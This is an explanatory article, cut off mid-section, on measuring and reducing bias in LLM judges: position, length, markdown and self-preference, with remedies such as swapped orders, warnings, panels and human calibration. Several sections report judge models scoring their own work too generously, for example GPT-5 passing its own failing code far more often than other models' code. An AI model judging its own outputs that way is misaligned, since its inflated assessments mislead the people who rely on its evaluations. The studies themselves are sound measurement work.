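The target is the answer with the feature being tested, such as the longer answer. Suppose a judge compares each of 50 answers with a padded version, which is the target. It prefers the padded version 30 times, prefers the original 10 times, and calls 10 ties. Its score is 30/50 − 10/50 = +0.40. Scores range from −1, if the judge always chooses the original, to +1, if it always chooses the padded version. With 50 pairs, the margin of error is about ±0.22.

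Reporting bias as an absolute value can make opposite results look alike. To measure self-preference, Ye and colleagues compared the score a judge gave its own answers with the scores other judges gave them, and reported the absolute difference. The error was 7.5% for Claude 3.5, which overrated its own answers, and 8.9% for ChatGPT, which underrated its own.

A score near zero doesn't prove that a judge ignores the feature. The judge may call nearly every pair a tie, or it may prefer padding on some questions and brevity on others. The tie rate and separate scores for each type of question help distinguish these cases.

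### Five judges on controlled pairs

Soumik wrote 50 questions on mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, creative writing and following instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the answer pairs for three tests:

- **Position:** the same answer appeared twice.
- **Formatting:** one answer was in markdown, a simple code for headings, bullet points and bold text, and the other had the same content in plain prose. The judges saw both orders.
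- **Length:** one answer was an expansion of the other. The short versions averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178.

An unbiased judge should call all of these ties. Another 25 pairs differed in quality, because each matched a full answer, averaging 485 words, with a copy cut off after about 40% of its length. The judge should prefer the full answer in these pairs.

The experiments ran between April and June 2025, so the judges are older models:

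| Judge | Markdown over prose | Longer over shorter | Chose the complete answer over the cut one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 96% |

Position bias was at most 0.04 for every judge. Formatting had the largest effect on all of them except Llama, which had a slightly stronger preference for length.

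Soumik concludes that Claude prefers concise answers, but a score of −0.12 means it chose the shorter answer only six more times than the longer one in 50 pairs. That could easily be chance, unless it called most of the other pairs ties. The positive scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are too large to dismiss as chance. They may still partly reflect reasonable preferences, because nobody checked whether people also found the 178-word answers more helpful than the 64-word ones.

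Claude and GPT-4o had little or no preference for padding, but in the test with cut answers they still chose the longer answer when it was more complete. That test is less informative for Llama and the two Gemini models, because a judge that always chose the longer answer would also get 100%.

### Do people prefer markdown too?

A preference for markdown is a bias only if the formatting doesn't help the reader. To check this, Soumik and a volunteer each compared 30 of the formatting pairs, without knowing which position would contain the markdown. They chose the markdown version in 57% of their verdicts. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%.

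The figure for Llama understates its preference because Llama called ties on about seven of the 30 pairs, whereas the two people never called a tie. Llama chose plain prose on only one pair. Its score on these pairs is +0.70, well above its +0.40 on the full set, so the 30 pairs may not be typical.

The two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs, about as often as two people guessing at random. One of them had designed the experiment. A third volunteer chose the first answer every time, and Soumik left those verdicts out. Soumik gives a margin of error of 13 percentage points for the human figure, but two people can't represent readers in general, so the true uncertainty is larger. The gap for Gemini 2.5 Pro is probably real, but the gap for Llama is less certain.

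The type of question also made a large difference. Claude scored +1.00 for markdown on mathematics and 0.00 on creative writing. GPT-4o scored +0.10 overall, but it favored markdown on factual questions (+0.40) and disfavored it on creative writing (−0.45). Soumik acknowledges that headings and lists may make a technical answer easier to use, and the human check was too small to test this topic by topic. Developers whose systems format answers differently should therefore run the test on their own questions, with several people who resemble the intended readers.

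### Why studies disagree about length

Norman and colleagues tested all five of these judges and found almost no verbosity bias in any. They report a correlation of only 0.001 between Llama 3.3 70B's verdicts and the difference in length, although the model scored +0.44 on Soumik's padded pairs.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of pairs. Norman and colleagues used ordinary MT-Bench answers, which differ in accuracy, relevance and much else. Length may decide the verdict only when the answers are otherwise about equal. Suppose 10% of the pairs are that close, and a judge always picks the longer answer in them. If length is unrelated to quality in the other 90%, the correlation between the verdict and which answer is longer will be about 0.10. On padded pairs, where the content is always equal, the correlation for the same judge would be +1.

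A tester also can't tell bias from sound judgment using the judge's choices on natural pairs alone. Longer answers are sometimes better because they cover more, so even a perfect judge's preferences could correlate positively with length. To detect bias, the tester would have to compare that correlation with the one in the human votes.

Even so, the correlations that Norman and colleagues report are surprisingly small. With 2,391 pairs, a judge that ignored length would typically have a correlation of about 0.02 in either direction by chance, but the correlations for all 21 judges were between 0.0004 and 0.0103. One possible cause is the way the calculation combined the two orders of each pair. If it reversed the verdict when the answers swapped places but didn't reverse the length difference, a real preference for length would cancel out. Until someone recalculates the correlations from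 the individual verdicts, they are weak evidence that verbosity bias has gone. Norman and colleagues also warn against concluding that it has, because they used only one judging prompt.

### Why studies disagree about position

Gemini 2.5 Flash had almost no position bias on identical answers, at most 0.04 on Soumik's scale. On real answers, Norman and colleagues measured a bias of 0.125. Their scale has a maximum of 0.5 and Soumik's has a maximum of 1, so without ties their result would be about 0.25 in size on Soumik's scale.

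Identical answers are probably too easy a test of position bias. A judge can detect that the texts match and return a tie, so the bias never affects the verdict. A tie is less obvious when two different answers are similar in quality. In Soumik's data, four of the five judges returned ties on only 3–4% of real MT-Bench pairs, while people called ties on 24%.

Soumik's own results on those pairs also show that order matters. When an answer had to win in both orders, and every other pair counted as a tie, ties rose from 3% to 14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4% to 21% for GPT-4o. Most of the new ties were presumably pairs where the verdict changed with the order.

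Harder questions often make position bias worse. Norman and colleagues tested 16 judges and found that swapping the answers changed a median of 9% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, which is harder. For Llama 3.3 70B, the share rose from 7.7% to 25.3%, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed fewer verdicts on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. Judges can also be less consistent when they compare more answers. When CALM's judges chose among three or four, most of them kept their choice less than half the time after the order changed.

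A position test should therefore use real pairs of answers from the judge's own task, including many of similar quality. Testing with identical answers is still an easy first check, because a judge that strongly prefers one position even when the answers are the same is clearly unsuitable.

### Does a judge favour its own answers?

Self-preference is harder to test because a judge's own answers may deserve the higher scores. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that Kimi K2.6 scored its own work 1.09 points higher than other models' work on a seven-point scale. But nearly all the other judges also rated Kimi's work among the best.

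One remedy is to compare the judge with an independent standard. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) takes the score a judge gives its own answers and subtracts a "gold" score that represents their actual quality. A judge that is lenient with everyone would still look biased, so the tester should do the same subtraction for other models' answers:

| | Judge's average score | Human average score | Difference |
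|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's own answers | 4.5 | 4.0 | +0.5 |
| Other models' answers | 3.8 | 3.2 | +0.6 |

In this invented example, the judge scores its own answers higher than the others, and higher than people score them. But it overrates the other answers slightly more, so there is no sign of self-preference.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a benchmark from October 2026, compared GPT-5.4's scores with those of human graders. GPT-5.4 scored its own answers 0.70 points lower than the humans did, and other models' answers 0.48 points lower on average. It was therefore slightly harsher on itself, but the difference is unremarkable because the gaps for individual models ranged from −1.04 to +0.36.

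### Replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's

Some studies test for bias by counting how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one. An unbiased judge may also do this, because a model that couldn't solve a problem may be unable to recognise the right solution, whoever wrote it.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this with a control:

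1. Find questions that the judge answered wrongly and another model answered correctly.
2. Measure the probability that the judge picks its own wrong answer over the correct one.
3. Replace the judge's answer with a wrong answer from a different model, and measure the probability again.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first. What remains is the extra preference for the judge's own answer.

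On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62% chance of winning, 19 percentage points more than the roughly 43% it gave other models' wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers a 35.5% chance, only 0.3 points more than it gave other models'. Across reruns of four earlier studies, controlling for how the judge treats other models' wrong answers accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original method had measured.

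Another model's wrong answer may be more obviously wrong than the judge's own, which would make the judge look biased when it isn't. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and got similar but less precise results. The part that remained tended to be larger for stronger models. In the Qwen2.5 family on MMLU, it grew steadily from 2.8 points for the 3B model to 19.3 for the 72B. Most of the judges date from 2024 or earlier, so the 89.6% may not apply to current models.

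### Judges that pass their own mistakes

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested newer judges on criteria that a computer program can check. They looked only at criteria that an answer had failed, and calculated a ratio:

self-preference ratio = share of its own failures that the judge wrongly passes / share of unrelated models' failures that it wrongly passes

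If a judge passes 12% of its own failures and 8% of other models' failures, the ratio of the two rates is 1.5. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, even if the judge is lenient overall.

On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the judge had to predict whether code would pass each test. The ratio was 20.2 for GPT-5, 6.0 for GPT-oss-120B and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 235B showed no clear self-preference, at 1.03 and 0.83. GPT-5's ratio is high partly because it rarely made mistakes about other models' code. No share can exceed 100%, so a ratio of 20 means that GPT-5 wrongly predicted a pass on at most 5% of the tests that unrelated models' code had failed.

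A strong model's failures may be harder to spot than a weak model's, which could also raise the ratio. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 209 tests that both had failed. GPT-5 was still about 5.5 times as likely to pass its own code, with a 95% interval from 3.1 to 12.8.

This control makes the tests equally hard, but the mistakes in the code can still be different. GPT-5 may misinterpret a problem in the same way when it writes the code and when it checks it. Its scores would then be wrong even if it had no tendency to favour its own work as such. There is some evidence that recognition plays a part. When nine open-weight judges had to identify which LiveCodeBench answers were their own, the ratio was 1.88 for the ones they recognised and 0.72 for the rest. This doesn't settle the cause, because the features that make an answer recognisable may also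 lead the judge to accept its mistakes.

The effect also varied by task. On IFEval, which checks simple instructions such as avoiding commas, GPT-5's ratio was 1.47, but the interval ran from 0.48 to 2.53, so there may have been no self-preference. On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues compared each judge with a majority vote of five models and adjusted for how strict the judge was overall. GPT-5 overscored itself by 4.6 points out of 100, enough to change the ranking of two closely matched models.

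Some judges also scored models from their own family too high. On HealthBench, Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 extra points and gave the 12B and 27B Gemma models 8.5 and 5.8. But GPT-5 scored GPT-oss-120B 1.5 points too low. It is therefore sensible to use a judge from a different family, though scores aren't necessarily biased just because the judge and the model share a developer.

### When the judge is told who wrote the answer

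Chae and colleagues removed writing style from the test. Ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each made 30 selections of 20 ingredients for a story from the same list of 200. The same models then scored all 300 selections without knowing which model had made each one. The models' preferences differed enough that a simple classifier identified which one had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

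After the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, the average self-preference was close to zero among eight of the ten judges. They left out the other two, which gave nearly everything the same scores. With all ten included, the first analysis found a preference of 0.18 points, but it disappeared when the researchers allowed self-preference to differ between judges. Those differences were large, with a standard deviation of 0.41 to 0.63 points, so a particular judge could still be biased even though the average was close to zero. A judge also has much less to recognise in its own choice of story ingredients than in a page of its own writing.

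In a second experiment, the researchers labelled selections for the judges as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", and half of the labels were false. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score by 0.43 points on average, whether or not the label was true, and all ten judges gave higher scores under that label. Most judges raised the scores of work labelled as their own and also lowered those of work labelled as another model's.

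The true author made no difference in this experiment, but this is not further evidence against self-preference, because the researchers had matched the selections using each judge's own earlier scores. Those scores already included any preference the judge had shown without labels, so the matching had accounted for it.

The labels also changed the scores of full-length research proposals. On a ten-point scale, labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 points and its novelty score by 0.24, but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12. A developer can run the same test on any judge by having it score each answer twice, once under each label, and comparing the results.

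## Reducing bias with prompts, swapped orders and several judges

A developer who finds a bias can change the answers before the judge sees them, change the prompt, or collect more verdicts. Putting the answers into one format, supplying a rubric, asking for reasoning before the verdict, and warning the judge about the bias add no calls to the judge. Asking the judge to criticise its own verdict or to judge each pair in both orders at least doubles the number of calls, and a panel of nine models multiplies it by nine. The remedies that add calls are not always better, and several of them reduce one bias while increasing another.

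### Making the answers alike

A short program can strip headings, bullet points and bold text from both answers so that the judge can't prefer one for its markdown. Soumik recommends doing this before comparing models that format their answers differently, but none of the strategies in that study includes it, so its effect on accuracy is unknown. Removing formatting is also the wrong remedy when formatting is part of the task, such as when the user asked for a table.

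Length is harder to equalise because someone has to rewrite the answers. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models summarise 200 science articles from the Guardian and four LLM judges compare the summaries. The longer summary won about 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. The researchers then set a target length for each summary. Asking the models for that length didn't work well, and one model came within 10% of the target on only 7% of its first drafts. A program therefore counted the words and sent each draft back with the size of the error until the length was right. The average difference in length between winner and loser fell from 13 or 14 words to about one, and the longer summary's share of wins fell to 57%.

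This works when the evaluator controls how the answers are written. If a company's chatbot writes long answers, a test on shortened versions doesn't evaluate the answers its customers read.

### Rubrics and reasoning

Soumik compared several remedies on the same five judges, using 400 pairs from MT-Bench and 200 from LLMBar. The rubric asked for scores from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. "Reasoning first" required a step-by-step analysis before the verdict. "Both orders" showed each pair twice with the answers swapped, and recorded a tie unless the two verdicts agreed. The paper's text and tables conflict in places, so these percentages of correct verdicts come from the tables:

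| Benchmark and judge | Plain prompt | Rubric | Reasoning first | Both orders | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.0 | 66.2 | 66.7 | 65.5 |
| MT-Bench: Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 58.8 | 69.5 |
| MT-Bench: GPT-4o | 65.0 | 64.0 | 65.4 | 66.5 | 65.7 |
| MT-Bench: Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 67.2 | 66.0 | 68.0 | 69.5 |
| MT-Bench: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 65.5 | 65.5 | 68.2 | 71.0 |
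| LLMBar: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5 | 84.0 | 83.5 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| LLMBar: Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 87.0 | 70.0 | 78.0 |
| LLMBar: GPT-4o | 73.4 | 71.9 | 76.4 | 62.3 | 65.3 |
| LLMBar: Llama 3.3 70B | 66.5 | 58.5 | 70.5 | 60.0 | 53.5 |
| LLMBar: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 | 78.5 | 81.0 |

On MT-Bench, a change of less than 4 or 5 points could easily be chance.

The rubric did little by itself, and it lowered Llama's score on LLMBar by 8 points. Its five criteria were vague, and scoring answers on clarity may have hurt on LLMBar, where the wrong answer is often better written.

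Having judges reason before answering was the safest remedy, since it lowered no judge's score on either benchmark. Claude gained the most, about 7 points on MT-Bench and 13 on LLMBar, perhaps partly because reasoning made it more decisive. Its ties on MT-Bench fell from 24% of pairs to 4%. One answer is always better on LLMBar, so if Claude's ties also fell there, it would have gained from each tie that became a correct choice. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before answering anyway, gained almost nothing.

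Reasoning also weakened the preference for markdown. On Soumik's scale from −1 to +1, Claude's score fell from +0.68 to +0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from +0.76 to +0.60. But with reasoning, GPT-4o went from being neutral about padding (−0.04) to preferring the longer answer (+0.26). A judge that lists what each answer covers may find more to list in the longer one. Combining all three remedies raised the score for length in four of the five judges. Developers who add a remedy for one bias should therefore retest for the others.

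The combination gave the best results on MT-Bench, raising Claude from 58.0% to 69.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 63.5% to 71.0%. Both gains are too large to be due to chance. Flash cost about 0.1 cents per comparison, compared with 1.5 cents for Claude. But on LLMBar, the same combination lowered Llama from 66.5% to 53.5%.

### Warnings and self-criticism

An LLM judge may be swayed by a fake citation even when it can recognize that the citation proves nothing. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a reminder reduces this kind of bias. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B as judges on seven biases, with 500 items for each bias. For three of the biases, they wrote new tests that made the wrong answer more impressive and the right one less so, for example by adding invented citations to the wrong answer.

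One study compared three remedies for bias in LLM judges. The first was a warning that named and described the bias before the judge saw the answers. The second was self-criticism, in which the judge gave a verdict, considered whether the bias had influenced it, and then decided again. In the third, the criticism came from RBD-8B, a small model trained to detect four of the seven biases studied.

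The table shows results for three biases. The figures for position are the percentage of verdicts that stayed the same when the answers were swapped, and the rest are the percentage of correct verdicts:

| Bias and judge | No remedy | Warning | Self-criticism | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False authority: Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8 | 90.6 | 84.4 | 81.2 |
| False authority: gpt-oss-120b | 71.2 | 82.8 | 82.4 | 77.6 |
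| False authority: Gemma 4 26B | 51.0 | 74.8 | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| Verbosity: Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.0 | 95.2 | 98.6 | 97.8 |
| Verbosity: gpt-oss-120b | 95.0 | 94.4 | 95.8 | 97.2 |
| Verbosity: Gemma 4 26B | 76.4 | 75.4 | 91.6 | 89.4 |
| Position: Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.4 | 85.6 | 91.8 | 82.0 |
| Position: gpt-oss-120b | 80.0 | 83.9 | 78.2 | 76.2 |
| Position: Gemma 4 26B | 83.7 | 86.4 | 87.8 | 60.4 |

Self-criticism improved 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias, all except gpt-oss-120b on position bias. The warning improved 13 and slightly worsened seven, but it was the best remedy for false authority with every judge. Of the 106 errors Claude made on that test without a remedy, the warning fixed 62 and self-criticism fixed 28. When Claude reviewed its own verdict, it typically identified the citation as fake but still labelled the verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the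 question.

The trained detector did worse than using no remedy in five of nine cases on biases outside its training. It also made all three judges less consistent on position bias, which its training had covered, so unfamiliar biases can't be the whole explanation.

Self-criticism can work better when the prompt names the bias. Yin and colleagues also asked Claude to check for "any systematic bias" without naming one. For position and emotional tone, this worked as well as naming the bias, but the gain shrank from 4.6 points to 0.8 for verbosity and from 5.6 to 2.0 for false authority. The paper calls the general prompt nearly as effective, which overstates its effect on those last two biases. Attributing the first verdict to another model instead of Claude made almost no difference, so Claude wasn't just favoring its own decision.

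These tests can't detect overcorrection very well. In the three new ones, the impressive answer is always wrong, so a judge that penalized every citation would get a perfect score on false authority, even though it would also mark down good answers with real sources. A developer who adds a warning should also test it on pairs where the answer with the citation is correct.

Some of the gain from self-criticism may also come from reviewing the judgement a second time. The verbosity test uses maths problems, where a second look can catch errors unrelated to length. Asking the judge to review its judgement without mentioning bias would have separated the two effects.

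### Judging in both orders

The standard remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and keep a winner only if the two verdicts agree. In Soumik's comparison, this raised scores on MT-Bench by 0.7 to 4.7 points and lowered them on LLMBar by 1.5 to 11.1 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on LLMBar fell from 83.5% to 76.0%, although its judgment had not worsened.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose one answer in every pair is truly better, and a judge picks it in both orders for 76% of pairs, in only one order for 15%, and in neither for 9%:

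| Verdicts on a pair | Share of pairs | Points from one order | Points if a split is a tie | Points if a split earns half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right in both orders | 76% | 76 | 76 | 76 |
| Right in one order | 15% | 7.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Wrong in both orders | 9% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | 83.5 | 76 | 83.5 |

With a single order, the judge gets about half of the split pairs right by luck. Calling them ties lowers the score, because the set contains no true ties and every such answer is wrong. Giving half credit for each tie brings the score back to 83.5%.

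On MT-Bench, people called 24% of Soumik's pairs ties, so a tie can be the right verdict. Suppose a share t of the split pairs are true ties. A single order gets none of these right and half of the others, for a score of (1 − t)/2 on the split pairs. Calling every split a tie scores t. Swapping therefore raises accuracy when:

t > (1 − t)/2, which means t > 1/3

When a judge picks opposite winners in the two orders, a developer should count the split as a tie only if more than a third of such pairs are true ties. A small set of human labels is enough to estimate that share. The rule assumes that a wrongly called tie earns no credit.

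Swapping the order of two texts tends to change the verdict when they are close in quality. Brocai and Becker cite earlier research in which swapping affected such pairs far more than pairs of different quality. Zarei and colleagues found a much weaker pattern when they measured similarity of wording. On a scale where 1 is the most similar, pairs whose verdict changed averaged 0.876 and pairs whose verdict stayed the same averaged 0.868. But nearly all their summaries were alike, and two texts can be worded similarly when only one of them is accurate.

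What to do with a split depends on how the developer will use the verdict:

- If two answers can be equally good, record a tie.
- If exactly one answer is right, send the pair to a person or a stronger judge.
- If only the overall win rate matters, give each answer half a win.

Showing each pair once in a random order also cancels the effect of a constant position preference on the overall win rate. This takes half as many judgments as showing both orders, but it doesn't show which verdicts depend on the order.

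Averaging the two orders makes results fairer but not much more accurate. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,850 pairs from RewardBench and JudgeBench, giving half credit for exact ties, and called averaging "a robustness step rather than a source of accuracy". Discarding pairs on which the two orders disagree can also leave little data. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), a study of judges for image editing, swapping the order reversed one judge's verdict on 60.9% of pairs, while repeating the same prompt reversed it on 10.5%. Accepting the winner from one order when the other gives a tie keeps more verdicts.

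### Letting the judge call a tie

Zarei and colleagues also tried giving the judge a tie option, so that it wouldn't have to guess. They tested four judges, each with the article before and after the two summaries. With an ordinary prompt, the tie option made verdicts less consistent between the two summary orders in six of the eight combinations. Many judges picked a winner in one order and a tie in the other. When the article came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 used the option on only one of 1,200 pairs, but its inconsistent pairs still rose from 53.2% to 69.8%.

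The tie option worked better when the judge also wrote an analysis of both summaries before comparing them on each of four criteria. For GPT-4o-mini with the summaries placed first, the share of inconsistent verdicts was:

| | No tie option | Tie option |
|---|---|---|
| No written analysis | 82.2% | 61.1% |
| Written analysis first | 63.2% | 36.4% |

Across the eight combinations, using both remedies cut inconsistency by 44–65%, largely by producing ties. Judges called a tie in both orders on 51–67% of comparisons and chose the same winner in both on only 9–29%, compared with 37–73% when they had the analysis but no tie option. A judge that always answered "tie" would be perfectly consistent, and the study has no human labels for checking whether these ties were justified. Some probably were, because most of the stable ties concerned qualities such as fluency, on which the summaries differed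 little. Median inconsistency was 4.0% for fluency and 42.7% for informativeness.

The layout of the prompt affected the direction of the bias. In seven of the eight combinations, judges favoured the summary next to the article. When the article came first, DeepSeek chose whichever summary came first in both orders on 52% of pairs, and whichever came second on 1%. When the article came last, the figures were 7% and 26%. Position tests should therefore use the exact layout the judge will have in practice.

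### What a panel averages out

A panel asks several models for a verdict and averages the scores or takes a vote. This helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. Suppose the errors of k judges each have variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r. The variance of the average error is:

[kσ² + k(k − 1)rσ²] / k² = σ² × [r + (1 − r)/k]

The part in brackets is the fraction of one judge's error variance that remains. Adding judges shrinks (1 − r)/k towards zero but leaves r untouched:

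| Correlation between judges | 3 judges | 9 judges | 32 judges | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 11% | 3% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 47% | 29% | 23% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 47% | 42% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 73% | 64% | 61% | 60% |

The correlation is high. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven companies on three sets of language questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another. Each question had labels from 100 people. On the main set, the average correlation was 0.391, so 0.391 + 0.609/9 ≈ 46% of the variance remained, the same as with 2.18 independent judges. Adding many more models makes little difference. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 judges were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 independent votes on the same three sets.

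Kohli's panel barely beat its best member on one set and lost to it on the others:

| Test | Majority of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% |

This comparison puts the panel at a disadvantage, because nobody can identify the best judge without labels. On MNLI, the panel beat its nine judges' average of 67.5% by 4.5 points. A panel is therefore a reasonable safeguard against picking a weak judge when a developer has no labels, but a developer who has some can often do better by using them to pick one good judge.

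Even when all nine judges agreed, as they did on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI questions, their label was wrong 9.1% of the time. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the correct label was whichever one most people chose. But on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 independent votes.

Choosing models from different companies helped less than one might expect. The three most strongly correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason first raised the average correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors.

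It may be better to choose members that make different mistakes. Li, Yu and Li started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced up to two of them with less accurate but less redundant ones, which raised panel accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The search compared thousands of panels on the same items, so some of this gain may be luck. Voting also helped small judges very little in *SLMJury* (2026), where the best three-judge vote beat the best single judge by only 0.06 points. Voting can even give worse results than a single judge. In *STRIVE* (2026), a group of weak judges reached 33% by majority vote, while its best member reached 47%.

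The formula describes errors that vary from item to item. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the judges share, so a panel whose members all prefer markdown will also prefer it, but it does reduce biases that differ between judges. If GPT-5 overscores its own answers by 4.6 points and four other judges are neutral, the average of the five will overscore them by only about 0.9 points. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that average bias in ratings of sentiment and toxicity fell as panels grew from two to five judges, with the largest gain coming from the second judge. Bias fell further when the judges also used different prompts and scales.

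### When judges debate

Judges can also discuss a case instead of voting on it. In *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a judge model scored two answers and another model, encouraged by its prompt to disagree, criticised the scores. The judge then reconsidered, and the exchange continued for three rounds. The researchers measured how often the final verdict stayed the same after a change such as swapping the order of the answers or padding one of them.

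Verdicts became less consistent after the first round and mostly stayed that way. When DeepSeek-V3 played both roles on MT-Bench, the share of verdicts that stayed the same after a swap fell from 82% to 72%. Consistency fell for every pairing of ordinary models. Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias, but they don't compare these results with unchanged reruns of the same debates. A debate involves much more generated text than a single verdict, so its outcome may vary more even when nothing changes. Consistency fell for all four biases tested, which also fits a general loss of stability.

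The critic's bias also seems to matter. When the critic was a model modified so that answer order could not affect it, 83% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts stayed the same after the answers were swapped, compared with 79% without any debate. General instability can't easily explain that improvement.

Debate seems a poor use of extra calls. In *SLMJury*, every debate was 0.69 to 3.29 points less accurate than its strongest member working alone. Having one model read several independent verdicts and then decide is safer. Ma and colleagues found that this was about as consistent as a single judge overall. GPT-4o-mini's consistency after a swap rose from 79% to 85% on one of the two datasets when it had four verdicts to read.

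### Majority votes, vetoes and human labels

A majority vote works badly when most judges are too lenient. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then judged all the feedback. People labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

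The researchers used the verdicts to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid, and compared the estimates with the human labels:

| Method | Largest error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 |
| Majority vote | 14.8 |
| Majority vote after repairing unreadable verdicts | 4.8 |
| Veto by any four judges, after the same repair | 2.8 |
| Regression using labels for five models | 1.2 |

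Most of the majority vote's error came from missing verdicts. About 9.7% of verdicts were missing or unreadable, often because a judge had misquoted the feedback or used the wrong label. The rule required eight votes of "valid", so every missing vote counted against the feedback. Matching the misquoted text to the original feedback reduced the missing share to 3.5% and lowered the error by 10 points.

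The minority veto rejects an item if at least four of the 14 judges object. This makes sense when judges rarely object to good work, because even a few objections then suggest a real problem. Missing votes do little harm, because they don't count as objections. Even on the unrepaired verdicts, the veto's largest error was 4.4 points, so changing the voting rule helped about as much as repairing the data. The veto caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% for the majority vote, and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

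The veto's estimates were accurate partly because its errors cancelled out. With 1,000 pieces of feedback, 75 of them invalid, its error rates would lead it to reject about 42 valid items and accept about 52 invalid ones. The estimated share of valid feedback would be 93.5%, close to the true 92.5%. But if a weaker model produced 300 invalid items and the error rates stayed the same, the estimate would be 88% when the true share was 70%. The right number of objections for rejecting an item therefore depends on the task, and Jain and colleagues needed human labels to choose four. No voting rule that relies on objections could have caught the 26% of invalid items that every judge accepted.

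Their regression uses the labels to estimate each judge's leniency. It models the share of model i's feedback that judge j accepts as:

P_ij = g_i × s_j + (1 − g_i) × (1 − c_j)

Here g_i is the share of model i's feedback that is truly valid, s_j is the judge's sensitivity and c_j is its specificity. Fourteen judges and 14 models give 196 acceptance rates, from which the regression estimates 42 unknowns. A high acceptance rate could come from good feedback or a lenient judge, and without labels the largest error was 15.8 points. Labels for one model made the regression about as accurate as the best vote. Labels for five models reduced the error to 1.2 points but took about 200 hours of work to collect.

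The comparison with the veto is somewhat unfair, because the regression's 1.2 is an average over tests that each held out one model, while the veto's 2.8 is its worst result on six models. However, Jain and colleagues report that, with labels for at least four models, even the regression's worst result beat the best vote.

The regression also assumes that a judge is equally lenient with every model, which is false if the judge favours models from its own family. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) describes a correction that doesn't need this assumption. It adjusts the judge's confidence to match its actual accuracy within many overlapping groups of answers, such as long answers or answers from the judge's own family. In tests on pairwise preferences, this made the judge more accurate and reduced miscalibration, even for groups that the researchers had not specified. The guarantee covers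 only errors that are predictable from the information the method uses about each answer, so the method can't correct a bias that this information doesn't reveal.

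## Correcting reported results for the judge's errors

Better prompts and extra verdicts reduce a judge's errors but don't remove them, so the share of answers it passes still differs from the share that are correct. An evaluator can correct the reported figure with a calibration set, a sample of answers with both human labels and judge verdicts. The corrected figure usually has a much wider margin of error than the raw one. Sometimes the margin is so wide that the evaluator would do better to use the human labels alone.

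### Why a raw pass rate is biased

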